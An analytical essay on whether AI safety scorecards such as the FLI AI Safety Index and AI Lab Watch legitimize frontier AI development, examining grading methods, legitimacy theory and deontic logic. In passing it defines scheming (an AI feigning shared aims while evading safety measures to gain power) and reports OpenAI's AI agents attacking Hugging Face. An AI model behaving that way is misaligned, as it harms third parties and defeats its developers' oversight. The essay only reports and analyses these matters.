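# Whether grading and ranking AI companies' safety practices legitimizes frontier AI development

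## The scorecards and the dispute about them

An AI safety scorecard grades several AI companies on the same list of safety practices, such as testing models for dangerous abilities or protecting employees who report problems. Nonprofits and individual researchers publish these scorecards, mostly in the hope that public comparison will push companies to do better. Some opponents of the industry object to scorecards altogether. They believe that nobody should be building frontier AI, and that calling one company the best, or the least bad, helps all of them continue. They fear that scorecards legitimize the industry, meaning that they make its work seem acceptable to the employees, investors, legislators and members of the public whose support or tolerance it needs.

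The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) ranked nine companies, and Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, came first with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. One of the six graded areas was existential safety, a company's preparedness to prevent its systems from causing human extinction or permanent loss of human control. The best grade in that area was a D+, which Anthropic shared with OpenAI, and six of the nine companies got an F. (The institute's summary text gives the best grade in this area as C-, which does not match its own table.) The reviewers therefore gave first place to a company that they thought badly unprepared for the worst harm its products might cause.

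### What the companies are building and what they promise

All nine companies build general-purpose AI, which means systems that can write software, answer legal questions or plan an experiment without a separate design for each task. Frontier development means building such systems at or beyond the highest level of capability reached so far. That level keeps rising, so a company's record with its existing systems is only partial evidence about the next ones.

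Many of the companies have published a safety framework, a policy on which dangers they test for and what they will do when they find them. A typical framework names some dangerous abilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and describes a threshold for each. It then lists the safeguards the company will put in place once a model reaches the threshold. It may also contain a pause commitment, a promise to stop development or release if a model reaches a stated danger threshold. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, proposed such frameworks in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have one, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The frameworks' stated aim is to keep risks at an acceptable level. Much of the dispute over scorecards stems from that aim, because a company that writes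 its own framework also decides what counts as acceptable.

Outsiders began checking the companies' policies almost at once. In October 2023 the British government published 42 recommended practices for frontier developers, and six leading companies released their safety policies on the same day. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared the policies with the recommendations in a rapid review and found that the companies fell short. Zach Stein-Perlman, one of the reviewers, later made his own scorecard.

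### The three main scorecards

The AI Safety Index comes from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. It has the widest scope of the three, covering present-day harms, corporate governance and openness as well as catastrophic risk. Seven outside experts grade the companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and an optional company questionnaire, and FLI publishes the average of their grades. The first edition, in November 2024, covered six companies. Three more have followed, and FLI staff plan two a year. They say that competition may reward profit over safety, and that the index is meant to counter this by using visible, comparable grades to create reputational pressure.

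SaferAI, a French nonprofit that specialises in risk management, rates only companies' safety frameworks. Its founder, Siméon Campos, directed the development of the ratings. SaferAI's staff adapted the way other dangerous industries manage risk into a five-point scale, on which anything above four meant strong risk management. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* reported that every company was still far from that mark. By July 2025 SaferAI was scoring frameworks in percentages on 65 criteria. According to Semafor, a company gets 0% on a criterion if its framework never mentions the principle, and 100% if it has carried out the relevant measures in exemplary fashion. Campos told Semafor that at first the companies "weren't even writing down their plans", and that many of the plans they had since written were far from adequate. The work continued in December 2025, when Stelling, Murray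 and colleagues (2025) applied 65 weighted criteria to twelve companies' frameworks. They asked what the documents commit each company to do, a question with some legal weight now that legislators have begun to build the frameworks into reporting rules.

AI Lab Watch was the work of one person. Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, described it as unincorporated, unfunded and "just me". He collected actions that AI companies could take against extreme risks and scored each company on what it had publicly done. He later rebuilt the scorecard from scratch, and in July 2025 the weighted totals on AI Lab Watch stood at 27% for Anthropic, 21% for Google DeepMind and 17% for OpenAI. Meta had 5%, xAI and Microsoft 3% each, and DeepSeek 1%. The leaders' totals came from seven categories:

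| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% |
| Sharing information about risks | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% |

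"Scheming" here means that an AI system pretends to share its developers' aims while it works around their safety measures to gain power. Each category adds its weight times its score to the total, so risk assessment gave Anthropic about 12 points (0.27 × 44) and safety research about 9.5 (0.14 × 68). Together, those two categories made up more than three quarters of its total score of 27. Google DeepMind scored higher than Anthropic on scheming, security and planning, though both companies scored in single figures on scheming and security. A reader who cared most about loss of control could reasonably have reversed the order of the top two, or decided that the order hardly mattered.

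Stein-Perlman wrote on the site that he endorsed "the words more than the numbers", and he called the scores and weights largely judgement calls. When he announced the rebuilt version in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he said that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. One reader asked why it then displayed so many numbers. Stein-Perlman answered that they conveyed real information, that they were "much better than nothing", and that he knew of no good way to play them down without losing their value. Another reader thought it silly to score companies by guesswork and asked what 100%, 50% or 37% would mean. Nobody in the exchange gave a definition. One of the site's designers defended the table as a guide to where the interesting material lay, which is a sensible use but does not require an overall score.

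The site is no longer maintained. Stein-Perlman posted a notice that he had stopped as of September 2025 and that he "may return or hand it off to someone else in the future." He gave no reason there. His last post for the project, *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)*, surveys how the companies lobby and does not mention stopping. It was still the newsletter's latest issue in Reletter's *AI Lab Watch* listing nine months later. Stein-Perlman's later forum profiles describe research into where donors should give and list AI Lab Watch as a former project. He may have found work that he thought more useful. He published nothing that ties the decision to his doubts about the numbers or to a worry about legitimation, so it does not support either side of the dispute.

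### Reformist and abolitionist critics

Critics of the AI companies' conduct want different things from them. Reformists want frontier development to continue under better safety practices. Stein-Perlman took that side on one important point when he wrote that a responsible developer "shouldn't unilaterally pause". He thought such a company should talk openly about the "crazy situation it's in", its view of the risks and what it would do in different circumstances, and he added that none of the companies had done so. Someone could hold all these views and still favour a halt that bound every company at once. A scorecard is an obvious tool for reformists because it turns a general complaint into a list of things to fix.

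Abolitionist critics want to stop or prohibit frontier AI development, or the building of superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at practically every intellectual task. They disagree about how much to forbid and for how long, but many would lift the ban if someone showed that the technology was safe. They can accept that some companies test more carefully than others. They object to the development that all the graded companies are pursuing, and comparing those companies doesn't address whether it should happen at all.

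Some of the graders also support pausing AI development, so the dispute is not simply one between reformists and abolitionists. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which Stein-Perlman posted to a discussion forum that month. FLI's website now lists the index next to campaigns such as the Pro-Human AI Declaration. David Krueger of the University of Montreal, one of the seven reviewers in 2026, called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous" and welcomed their chief executives' recent gestures towards a coordinated pause or slowdown. The index recommends that Anthropic restore the pause commitments it had weakened. This background makes it hard to accuse FLI of wanting to flatter the industry, but the grades could still have that effect. FLI's record could even make the problem worse, because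 praise helps a company more when it comes from a known opponent.

The two camps also disagree about what dealing with companies achieves. In 2026 an unnamed commenter on Stein-Perlman's forum page defended the "marginalist" faction, the commenter's term for people who work within the system. OpenAI's AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and OpenAI had let outside investigators examine the incident and publish what they found. The commenter credited this openness to good people inside the company and to the good relations that two research groups, METR and Redwood, had kept up with it. The commenter thought the alarming details had probably done more for the cause of a pause than direct campaigning had so far. But OpenAI had limited the investigators to one week of activity and seven set questions, and a second commenter compared the result to a cover-up.

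Scorecard makers face a milder version of the same trade. FLI's reviewers rely partly on what companies choose to tell them in the questionnaire, so graders who refused all contact with the industry would know less about it. An abolitionist can accept this and still ask what the companies get in return.

### Three questions in one dispute

Arguments about scorecards tend not to get resolved because people answer one question with evidence about another. It helps to separate what graders state when they publish a grade, what else readers infer from it, and what happens because they published it. An abolitionist may think the D+ for existential safety is exactly right and still wish FLI had never published a ranking. A defender who replies that the grades are low is correct but hasn't answered that objection. Similarly, a critic who finds a flattering headline has shown how one journalist read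 the index, but not that any company benefited.

FLI's reviewers made fairly limited claims in July 2026. They graded each company's practices against a standard and ranked the companies. The grades indicate whether a company's practices are good enough, but the ranking does not, since some company comes first even if all of them fail. The reviewers backed up their grades by calling the industry's efforts on existential safety "entirely inadequate".

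Readers may mistake the best grade for a finding that a company is the safest. Within days, the journalist Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, introduced Anthropic as "the safest AI company in the world" according to independent experts. The experts had not claimed that. They had graded the practices of nine companies and had not measured how safe the companies' systems are. Krishan meant the phrase ironically, because the article was about a reported link between Anthropic's technology and a missile strike that killed around 120 girls at a school in Iran. FLI's panel had itself held that link against the company. The article is therefore poor evidence that the index made Anthropic look good, but better evidence that even a hostile writer can easily turn "best of nine" into "safest".

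Other journalists also reported the low grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) put Anthropic in first place but with "only a C+ overall". The headline of eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) does not name the top-ranked company. Digital Journal's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP, reported both Anthropic's top score and the industry's failure to deal with existential threats. Four articles are too few to show what the public concluded, but they show that coverage of a ranking is not always praise.

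A scorecard's format can also suggest things that no grader wrote. Letter grades come from school, where the course is worth taking and a C+ is a pass. FLI's website presents its advice to each company as a way to raise future scores "with relatively modest effort". A reformist will read that as encouragement, but to an abolitionist it implies that current practice is only modestly short of acceptable, which is the point in dispute. A total of 27% gives a different impression of much the same company, though Stein-Perlman used different criteria and scored it a year earlier.

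Effects are the hardest of the three to establish. FLI wants its grades to pressure companies, while critics expect them to reassure the people companies depend on. Both could happen at once, with different firms or audiences. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, four months after the index came out, and raised a record sum of more than $81 billion. The day before, the Center for AI Safety had led a public statement against the company's risk-taking, which more than 1,000 people have now signed, including Nobel laureates. Anthropic was still criticized after ranking first in the index, and investors bought its shares despite the criticism. These events prove little about the ranking's effect, because measuring it would require knowing how investors, recruits and legislators would have treated the company if nobody had published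 the ranking.

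## What a safety grade measures and how it is computed

A grade, unlike a ranking, depends on a standard. The standard is absolute if it states what each grade requires regardless of how others perform, as in a driving test. Adding or removing a company can then change another company's rank without changing its grade. Mistral, a French developer with no grade in the previous edition, came last in the July 2026 AI Safety Index. Without Mistral, DeepSeek would have come last, with the same F and the same score.

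In its index, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) both ranks nine companies and grades them against an absolute standard. Its table lists the companies from the highest score to the lowest, with a grade in each cell. FLI gave its reviewers a written description of what an A, B, C, D or F means in each area, but those descriptions are in an appendix, so most readers see the order and the letters without the standard. A news story in Digital Journal called the index a "semiannual safety ranking", and Krishan compared Anthropic to "the best student in the class".

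### From evidence to letters

Each of the 37 indicators is a topic on which FLI's staff collect facts about every company. The indicators are grouped into six graded areas, which FLI calls domains. Information sharing has ten indicators, current harms has nine, and risk assessment has six. Safety frameworks, existential safety, and governance and accountability have four each. Some indicators are yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has endorsed a public call to prohibit superintelligence. Others are counts, test scores or long summaries of policy documents.

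Most of the evidence is public. It includes news reports, published test results, and the companies' own policies, research papers and system cards, which describe a model's abilities and how the company tested it. FLI emailed its questionnaire of about 35 questions to the companies in April 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. FLI stopped collecting evidence on 3 June and gave it to the reviewers the same day.

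Some of this material came from the other two scorecards. FLI took its safety-framework indicators from SaferAI, which also shared its underlying evidence, and based its list of companies' safety research on Stein-Perlman's list at AI Lab Watch. FLI's reviewers did all the grading themselves, but because of this overlap, Anthropic's first place in both the index and AI Lab Watch is weaker confirmation than two entirely separate studies would give.

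Each reviewer gives every company a letter grade for each domain within the reviewer's expertise. FLI sets no fixed weights for the indicators inside a domain, so the reviewers decide which matter most. For current harms, for example, Anthropic received a B- and Alibaba Cloud a C-, although Alibaba's model had the best score of the eight tested on HELM Safety, a Stanford test of how well models resist harmful requests and avoid discrimination. Alibaba's model scored 0.98 out of 1 and Anthropic's 0.96. The domain also covers other tests, privacy, serious incidents and military use, and the reviewers regarded passing safety tests as "basic functionality". That view is reasonable, but another panel could have weighed the same evidence differently and ranked the companies in another order.

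The staff then convert the letters into numbers on the American grade-point scale. An A+ is worth 4.3, an A 4.0, an A- 3.7, a B+ 3.3 and so on down to 0 for an F. The domain score is the average of the reviewers' numbers. FLI keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell from a score whether the reviewers agreed. For example, two Bs and two Ds average to the same C as four Cs. The reviewers sometimes disagreed. On governance, some found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported any retaliation against whistleblowers at those companies.

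### How absolute the standard is

FLI asked its reviewers to grade against absolute standards rather than on a curve. For existential safety, an A requires a "comprehensive, evidence-based strategy with quantitative safeguards", and a B requires a strong strategy that is likely to prevent catastrophic risks. A D means the company's plans are vague or incomplete. An F means the company has "no credible strategy", and that it lacks safeguards or increases exposure to catastrophic risk.

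The reviewers seem to have applied this scale leniently to the leading companies. They found "no explicit safety strategy" at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, which sounds much like the description of an F, but they gave Anthropic and OpenAI a D+ and Google DeepMind a D. FLI says these companies scored above the rest only because of their research record and their support for outside researchers. Its evidence sheets list 46 relevant publications since 2023 from Anthropic, 40 from Google DeepMind, 28 from OpenAI, nine from Meta, four from Alibaba and none from the other companies.

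Several of FLI's reviewers also thought that Anthropic and OpenAI were rushing into recursive self-improvement, in which AI is used to build better AI, which then builds better AI again, and that they could permanently lose control of their systems as a result. A strict grader could have given an F to any company doing this, regardless of what else it publishes, because it increases exposure to catastrophic risk. But failing everyone would have hidden a real difference between a company with dozens of safety papers and a company with none. The D+ preserves that difference but makes the standard less clear. The grades probably reflect some comparison with rivals as well as an absolute standard.

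### Averaging the six domains

The July 2026 results were:

| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Score | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | 2.01 | C |
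| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | 0.33 | F |

Besides the mismatch over the best existential-safety grade, FLI's written findings list OpenAI's overall grade as a C+, while the table lists it as a C. This report uses the table's figures. The table also shows that OpenAI had a C+ in the previous edition, so the C+ in the text may be left over from then.

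The overall score is the plain average of the six domain scores, so each domain counts for one sixth. This is an averaging rule, a way of computing a total in which strength in one area makes up for weakness in another. For Anthropic, the published letters give:

(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) ÷ 6 = 15.3 ÷ 6 = 2.55

FLI reports 2.66 because it averages the domain scores before rounding them to letters. It appears to round down, so a domain score of 2.6 would become a C+ (2.3) even though it is closer to a B- (2.7). FLI does not state this rule, but it would explain why all nine companies have a reported score above the average of their letters. Meta's letters average 1.05, for example, and its reported score is 1.32.

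The widely reported finding that no company did better than a C+ depends partly on how FLI rounds scores. If FLI rounded to the nearest letter, Anthropic's 2.66 would be a B- and OpenAI's 2.28 would be a C+. xAI and DeepSeek would each get a D-, leaving Mistral as the only company with an F. Small differences can also decide the order. Z.ai ranks above Alibaba Cloud by a hundredth of a point, even though Alibaba Cloud's letter grade is at least as good in every domain.

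Averaging matters more than rounding because it limits how far any one domain can move the overall grade. If the reviewers had given Anthropic an F for existential safety, its grades would average 14.0 ÷ 6 = 2.33, still a C+. The top-ranked company could therefore have no credible plan for keeping control of its systems and receive the same overall grade. A company with an A+ in five domains and an F in existential safety would average (5 × 4.3) ÷ 6 = 3.58, a B+.

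The overall letter grade also doesn't show which practices a company improved. If Anthropic earned a B for existential safety, which means having a strategy likely to prevent catastrophe, its score would rise from 2.66 to about 2.9 and its overall grade to a B-. If it instead moved from a B+ to an A- for information sharing, its score would rise to about 2.73, which is also a B-.

Existential safety also accounts for little of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI. The two companies have the same letter grade in that domain and in risk assessment. Nearly all of the 0.38-point gap comes from the other four domains, and governance contributes the most. Someone worried only about human extinction would find little reason in these grades to favour either company.

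Averaging is still reasonable because experts disagree about which harms matter most, and equal weights spare FLI from settling that question for everyone. FLI also publishes the domain grades, so readers who object to the weights can apply their own. The existential-safety grade does have some influence on the average. Without it, Anthropic's five remaining grades average 2.8, which would be a B-.

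An average treats the domains as substitutes, but publishing the instructions that govern a model's behaviour does not make up for having no reliable way to control the model. A veto rule, under which failure in one chosen area limits the total, would avoid this. The grade points are also a problem because they come from universities. The step from F to D- is worth 0.7 points and the step from D- to D only 0.3, and nothing in FLI's method connects those differences to amounts of danger.

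### What the reviewers could not check

FLI says it cannot verify individual company claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation given the stakes. Z.ai, for example, ticked every emergency measure listed in the survey, including a full live drill in the past year and a tested ability to withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours. In its summary, FLI credits Z.ai with "some meaningful incident-response infrastructure". That may be correct, but the assessment seems to rest at least partly on the company's own survey answers.

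The reviewers lack other important facts. Companies rarely disclose how much they spend on protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. FLI therefore leaves this spending out and looks instead at how companies assess the cybersecurity risks of their systems. It also acknowledges that its focus on documented practices may undervalue safety culture, such as whether engineers feel able to delay a release.

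Outside graders can't always distinguish secrecy from poor safety. Z.ai told FLI that it had an internal strategy for keeping highly advanced AI safe but had not published it, because the field was changing quickly and much remained uncertain. It received an F for existential safety. FLI's staff also rated 29 features of companies' whistleblowing policies from 0 to 10, giving a zero wherever they had no information. Z.ai skipped that part of the survey and scored zero on all 29 features.

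Openness therefore helps a company's grade both in information sharing, where one indicator is whether the company answered FLI's own survey, and in other categories, where it supplies the evidence for good grades. This is partly justified, since outsiders have no reason to rely on safeguards they cannot inspect, and a company with good practices can usually describe them. But a company may then get a low grade more because it disclosed little than because it was careless, and thorough documentation may account for much of a high grade.

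The reviewers also saw more information about released models than about those companies use internally. For Anthropic, the risk-assessment evidence was about Claude Opus 4.7, although FLI's sheets list Mythos as the company's strongest model. FLI focuses on public releases because companies disclose too little about internal use. That leaves a gap, since staff may use a new model for some time before anyone outside the company examines it. OpenAI told FLI that outside testing finished only after a period of broad internal use.

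### Good practices and dangerous systems

The index mostly measures practices and preparedness, meaning what a company tests, publishes, promises and plans for. The current-harms domain adds some outcomes, such as test results and lawsuits over deaths. None of the grades is an estimate of the probability of a catastrophe. Such an estimate would have to account for how capable a company's systems are, how likely they are to act against their developers' wishes and how often the safeguards would fail. FLI looked for something close to this, a public safety plan with numerical limits on the chance that a company's control methods fail, and found none at any of the nine companies.

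A careful company can be more dangerous than a careless one if it builds more powerful systems. Suppose good practices cut a company's chance of causing a catastrophe from 20% to 10%, while a careless rival with much weaker systems has a 1% chance. These numbers are invented, but the situation is plausible. FLI's evidence sheet describes Anthropic, which has the best grade, as "arguably" the "leading driver of the superintelligence race". DeepSeek, which has an F, did not have a model in the top ten when FLI chose its companies. The grades do not measure which company is more likely to cause a disaster.

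The same problem arises over time, because a company's grade may not change if its practices stay the same while its systems become more capable and more dangerous. FLI kept 35 of its 37 indicators from the previous edition so that readers could follow each company's progress. The existential-safety standard partly allows for growing danger, because FLI expects the quality of a company's strategy to keep pace with its ambitions. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of the reviewers, told FLI that the "capabilities race has become more extreme". He added that companies now planned to release new systems even when this was demonstrably unsafe.

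In its comments on risk assessment, the panel warned about safetywashing, which means using safety work or safety language to make a dangerous activity look acceptable. It was concerned that companies were "pushing their product as safer than alternatives" when the companies barely differed on the largest risks. Their existential-safety grades also differed little, ranging only from D+ to F, the narrowest range of any domain.

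## The argument that judging safety practices endorses the activity

The abolitionist case against scorecards does not depend on finding a mistake in the grades. Written out in steps, it goes like this:

1. Grading a company's safety practices applies a standard for doing frontier development well.
2. Applying that standard conveys that frontier development is permissible if a company does it well enough.
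3. Employees, investors, legislators and the public believe what the grades convey, and act on it.
4. This raises the companies' standing and makes a halt less likely.
5. The gains from grading, such as better practices and better information, do not outweigh that cost.

So people who want a halt should not grade the companies.

A reformist could accept the first four steps and see no harm in them, so the argument applies only to people who already want a halt. It also compares grading only with not grading at all, so someone who accepted it could still look for another way to grade, such as failing every company that builds frontier systems. Steps 1 and 2 are about what a grade means, which logic and examples can test. Steps 3 and 4 are about what audiences believe and do, so they need evidence. Step 5 weighs the results.

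### What legitimation means

Researchers who study organisations mostly use the sociologist Mark Suchman's definition of legitimacy. Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues (2016), in *Organizational Legitimacy*, quote it as a "generalized perception or assumption" that what an organisation does is "desirable, proper, or appropriate" by its society's norms, values and beliefs. Legitimation is the process of producing that perception. Suchman (1995), in *Managing Legitimacy*, separated three forms. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on self-interest, as when investors back a company because they expect to profit. Moral legitimacy rests on the belief that the company is doing something right. Cognitive legitimacy rests on familiarity, which means that people understand an activity and take it for granted.

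Scorecards seem most likely to produce cognitive legitimacy. A table published twice a year, with a winner and a list of suggested improvements, can make AI development look like an ordinary business, such as carmaking, that some firms conduct better than others. It can do this even though hardly anyone would read a C+ as proof that frontier development is right.

Legitimacy in this sense is a perception, so a grader can help produce it without approving of anything. Stating approval is different from presupposing it or causing it in others. FLI's reviewers stated no approval of frontier development, and their written findings were harsh.

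A statement presupposes a claim when people who assert the statement and people who deny it both take the claim for granted. "Anthropic's safety framework deserves a B-" and "Anthropic's safety framework does not deserve a B-" both presuppose that Anthropic has a safety framework, but neither presupposes that Anthropic should be building frontier AI. A speaker can add "and nobody should be building frontier AI" to either sentence without contradiction, just as one can say that a burglar opened a safe expertly and that the burglary was wrong.

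A grader causes approval if the grades lead readers to think better of frontier development, whatever the grader said or assumed. The argument against scorecards depends only on grades having this effect, and step 2 is one explanation of how they might.

Scrutiny can also make an organisation's position less secure. Deephouse and colleagues sort organisations into four states: accepted, proper, debated and illegitimate. People take an accepted organisation for granted, whereas they have recently examined and approved a proper one. Their example is a food company that is accepted by shoppers, who never think about it, and proper to government inspectors, who visit it. Even if the company passes inspection, its standing is less secure with the inspectors than with the shoppers. The effect of a scorecard therefore probably depends on how people already see the industry. Grading companies that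 everyone took for granted would invite questions, while grading companies that people already distrusted might settle some questions in their favour.

Deephouse and colleagues also discuss Hirsch and Andrews's distinction between performance challenges and value challenges. A performance challenge accuses an organisation of failing at its job, while "the values they serve are not at issue". A value challenge disputes whether anyone should be doing the job. Abolitionists make a value challenge, and they fear that scorecards replace it with a performance challenge. That fear is reasonable, although Hirsch and Andrews thought that both kinds could threaten an organisation's existence. FLI's existential-safety grades are also hard to classify, because having no credible plan to keep a product from killing everyone is worse than missing a target.

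Reputation is different again, because it concerns how favourably people see an organisation rather than whether they find it appropriate. First place could improve Anthropic's reputation compared with OpenAI's without changing anyone's view of frontier development. Step 4 holds only if the benefit reaches the whole industry, perhaps because one well-regarded company protects the rest.

### Whether a safety grade is a standard for building

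Step 1 is only loosely true. The main measures of success in frontier development are how capable the systems are and how well they sell. A safety grade measures how far a company limits the danger to everyone else, just as a pollution test at a steelworks measures what goes into the river and not the quality of the steel.

Step 1 is closer to the truth if it means that a company can earn a good grade and keep building. FLI's index allows this, since even an A for existential safety does not require the company to stop. But the index also records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, so its criteria are not entirely reformist. Another grader could reserve the A for companies that stop building, and step 1 would be false of that scorecard.

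On step 2, abolitionists who would lift a ban if frontier development were proven safe already believe it would be permissible if companies did it well enough. They object that the standard for "well enough" might be too low. FLI describes each grade but doesn't say which one would make frontier development acceptable, so readers have to choose their own pass mark, and by the usual school standards Anthropic has passed. A scorecard that called anything below an A for existential safety unacceptable would set a condition that no company comes close to meeting.

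### The gentle murder paradox

In 1984 the philosopher James Forrester published a puzzle about advice to wrongdoers in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. Suppose that Smith ought not to murder Jones, but that if he does, he ought to do it gently. In the standard system of deontic logic, these seemingly harmless statements imply that if Smith murders Jones, he ought to murder him.

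The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) explains the standard system with possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could go. Write O(p) for "it is obligatory that p". O(p) is true if p holds in every acceptable world, and at least one acceptable world always exists. The derivation uses two rules that follow from this:

- **Inheritance:** if p logically implies q, then O(p) implies O(q), because every world with p in it also has q in it.
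- **No conflict:** O(p) and O(not p) cannot both be true, because no world contains both p and its opposite.

Now let m stand for "Smith murders Jones" and g for "Smith murders Jones gently":

1. O(not m): Smith ought not to murder Jones.
2. If m, then O(g): if Smith murders Jones, he ought to do it gently.
3. m: Smith does murder Jones.
4. O(g): Smith ought to murder Jones gently (from lines 2 and 3).
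5. g implies m, because a gentle murder is still a murder.
6. O(m): Smith ought to murder Jones (from lines 4 and 5, by inheritance).

Line 6 contradicts line 1 by the no-conflict rule, yet the first three lines could clearly all be true. *The Simplest Solution to the Deepest Paradox of Deontic Logic* (Joaquin 2023) gives Forrester's own version, which starts from a duty to make a whole conditional true, O(if m, then g). Forrester needs an extra principle to get from there to line 2. The system described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lacks that principle, so the shorter derivation starts from line 2.

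If m is "the company builds frontier AI" and g is "the company builds frontier AI after testing it", the same steps derive a duty to build from "if you build, test first". The argument against scorecards claims less than this, since its step 2 is only about permission. If the derivation were sound, no abolitionist could consistently ask for a safety test from a company that was going to build frontier AI.

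One well-known repair treats conditional duty as a notion of its own. Write O(q | p) for "if p, it ought to be that q". In an early version from 1969, this is true if q holds in all the best worlds among those where p holds. To apply it to AI, one only has to rank three outcomes:

| Outcome | Abolitionist's ranking | Reformist's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds | Best | Second |
| The company builds after testing | Second | Best |
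| The company builds without testing | Worst | Worst |

"If you build, test first" is true on both rankings, because both put building with tests above building without them. The rankings differ only on whether the company should build at all, and a listener can't tell from the advice what the adviser thinks about that. Step 2 is therefore false as a claim about what such advice means.

The repair also stops the derivation at line 4. Among worlds with a murder, the best contain a gentle one, but Smith has no unconditional duty to murder gently because the best worlds overall contain no murder. Inheritance still holds among the worlds with a murder, but it yields only O(m | m), the trivial truth that the best worlds with a murder contain a murder.

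The standard system also avoids the paradox if we read the advice as O(if m, then g), without Forrester's extra principle. This is simpler, but it doesn't let a grader say that skipping the tests is worse than running them. Logicians count "if p, then q" as true whenever p is false, so a duty not to build makes both "if you build, test first" and "if you build, skip the tests" duties. To say which is worse, a grader needs a logic that ranks the forbidden outcomes.

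Philosophers have not agreed on a solution. Joaquin lists several and adds another, that the paradox is badly formulated because duties attach to commands, not to descriptions of what people do. All of these solutions avoid line 6, and philosophers disagree about which earlier step to give up.

A conditional duty can become unconditional when its condition is settled, for example because nobody can change it any more. Once a company has released a model it cannot recall, it has an unconditional duty to warn people about the model's dangers. Future frontier development is different because the companies could still stop. A company cannot argue that it will build anyway and so its only duty is to build carefully, just as Smith cannot plead that he had made up his mind. Abolitionists have good reason to object when people call frontier AI inevitable, because if it were, "nobody builds" would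 no longer be in the table and building after testing would be the best outcome left.

Both rankings in the table assume that careful building turns out better than careless building. Some abolitionists might deny this. If careless companies caused a frightening accident early on, governments might ban frontier development in time, whereas careful companies might avoid accidents until their systems were too powerful to control. On this third ranking, which puts careless building above careful building, "if you build, test first" is false. Logic alone cannot show which ranking is right, because that depends on what careful practice leads to. Critics of humane warfare have raised the same problem.

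### The law of war

People have long judged conduct within an activity without approving of the activity itself. International law, for example, has separate rules on when a state may go to war and on how its forces must fight, and the rules on fighting bind both sides. A soldier in an invading army who spares his prisoners obeys those rules even though the invasion is illegal. A court that convicts another soldier of shooting prisoners does not imply that the invasion would have been acceptable without the shootings.

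The law of war does contain a permission, however. The legal historian John Witt, in Just Security's *Oh, the Humanity*, pointed out that one of its first effects is to protect soldiers from prosecution for homicide, so killing that would be a crime in peacetime may be lawful in war. A scorecard has no comparable legal effect, since an A does not protect a company from a lawsuit. A statute that shielded companies from liability if they followed their own safety frameworks would be closer to the law of war, because it would grant a legal permission.

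Witt was reviewing *Humane* (2021), in which the Yale law professor Samuel Moyn argues that making war less cruel helped to prolong it. Laczo (2021), in *Samuel Moyn on the US’ Attempt to Humanise its Imperial Burden*, quotes Moyn's preface on how many people became "less committed to peace than to making America's global violence less cruel". Moyn's main example is the war on terror under President Obama. According to The Nation's *The Problem With Making War “Humane”*, Moyn argues that Obama used drones, precision weapons and new legal frameworks for targeted killing to expand the war while making it morally plausible to Americans. Moyn also thinks the effort to civilise war drew energy away from the peace movement. In the nineteenth century, the novelist Leo Tolstoy had feared that humane war would "break out more often or drag on endlessly", in the words of Publishers Weekly's *Humane*.

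Moyn's argument requires only that citizens tolerate a war more easily when they see less suffering, and that campaigners spend their time on how armies fight instead of whether they should. It does not require the law of war to approve of any war. Both effects have obvious counterparts in AI, but they are hard to demonstrate from the history of one country. Witt, a friend who teaches with Moyn, thinks Moyn gives too little weight to technology. Drones and guided missiles made more precise attacks possible, and they could also have made a long war easier to sustain regardless of what the lawyers did.

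Another difficulty is that states in earlier periods could evidently fight endlessly without being humane. History News Network's *Not Humane, Just Invisible* describes the heyday of the British empire as "an era of endless war", and according to The National Interest's *How Humane Wars are Inhumane*, Moyn himself thinks that efforts to humanise war in that period largely failed. Humane rules may still have prolonged the recent American wars, but *Humane* gives better evidence that this could happen than of how much it did.

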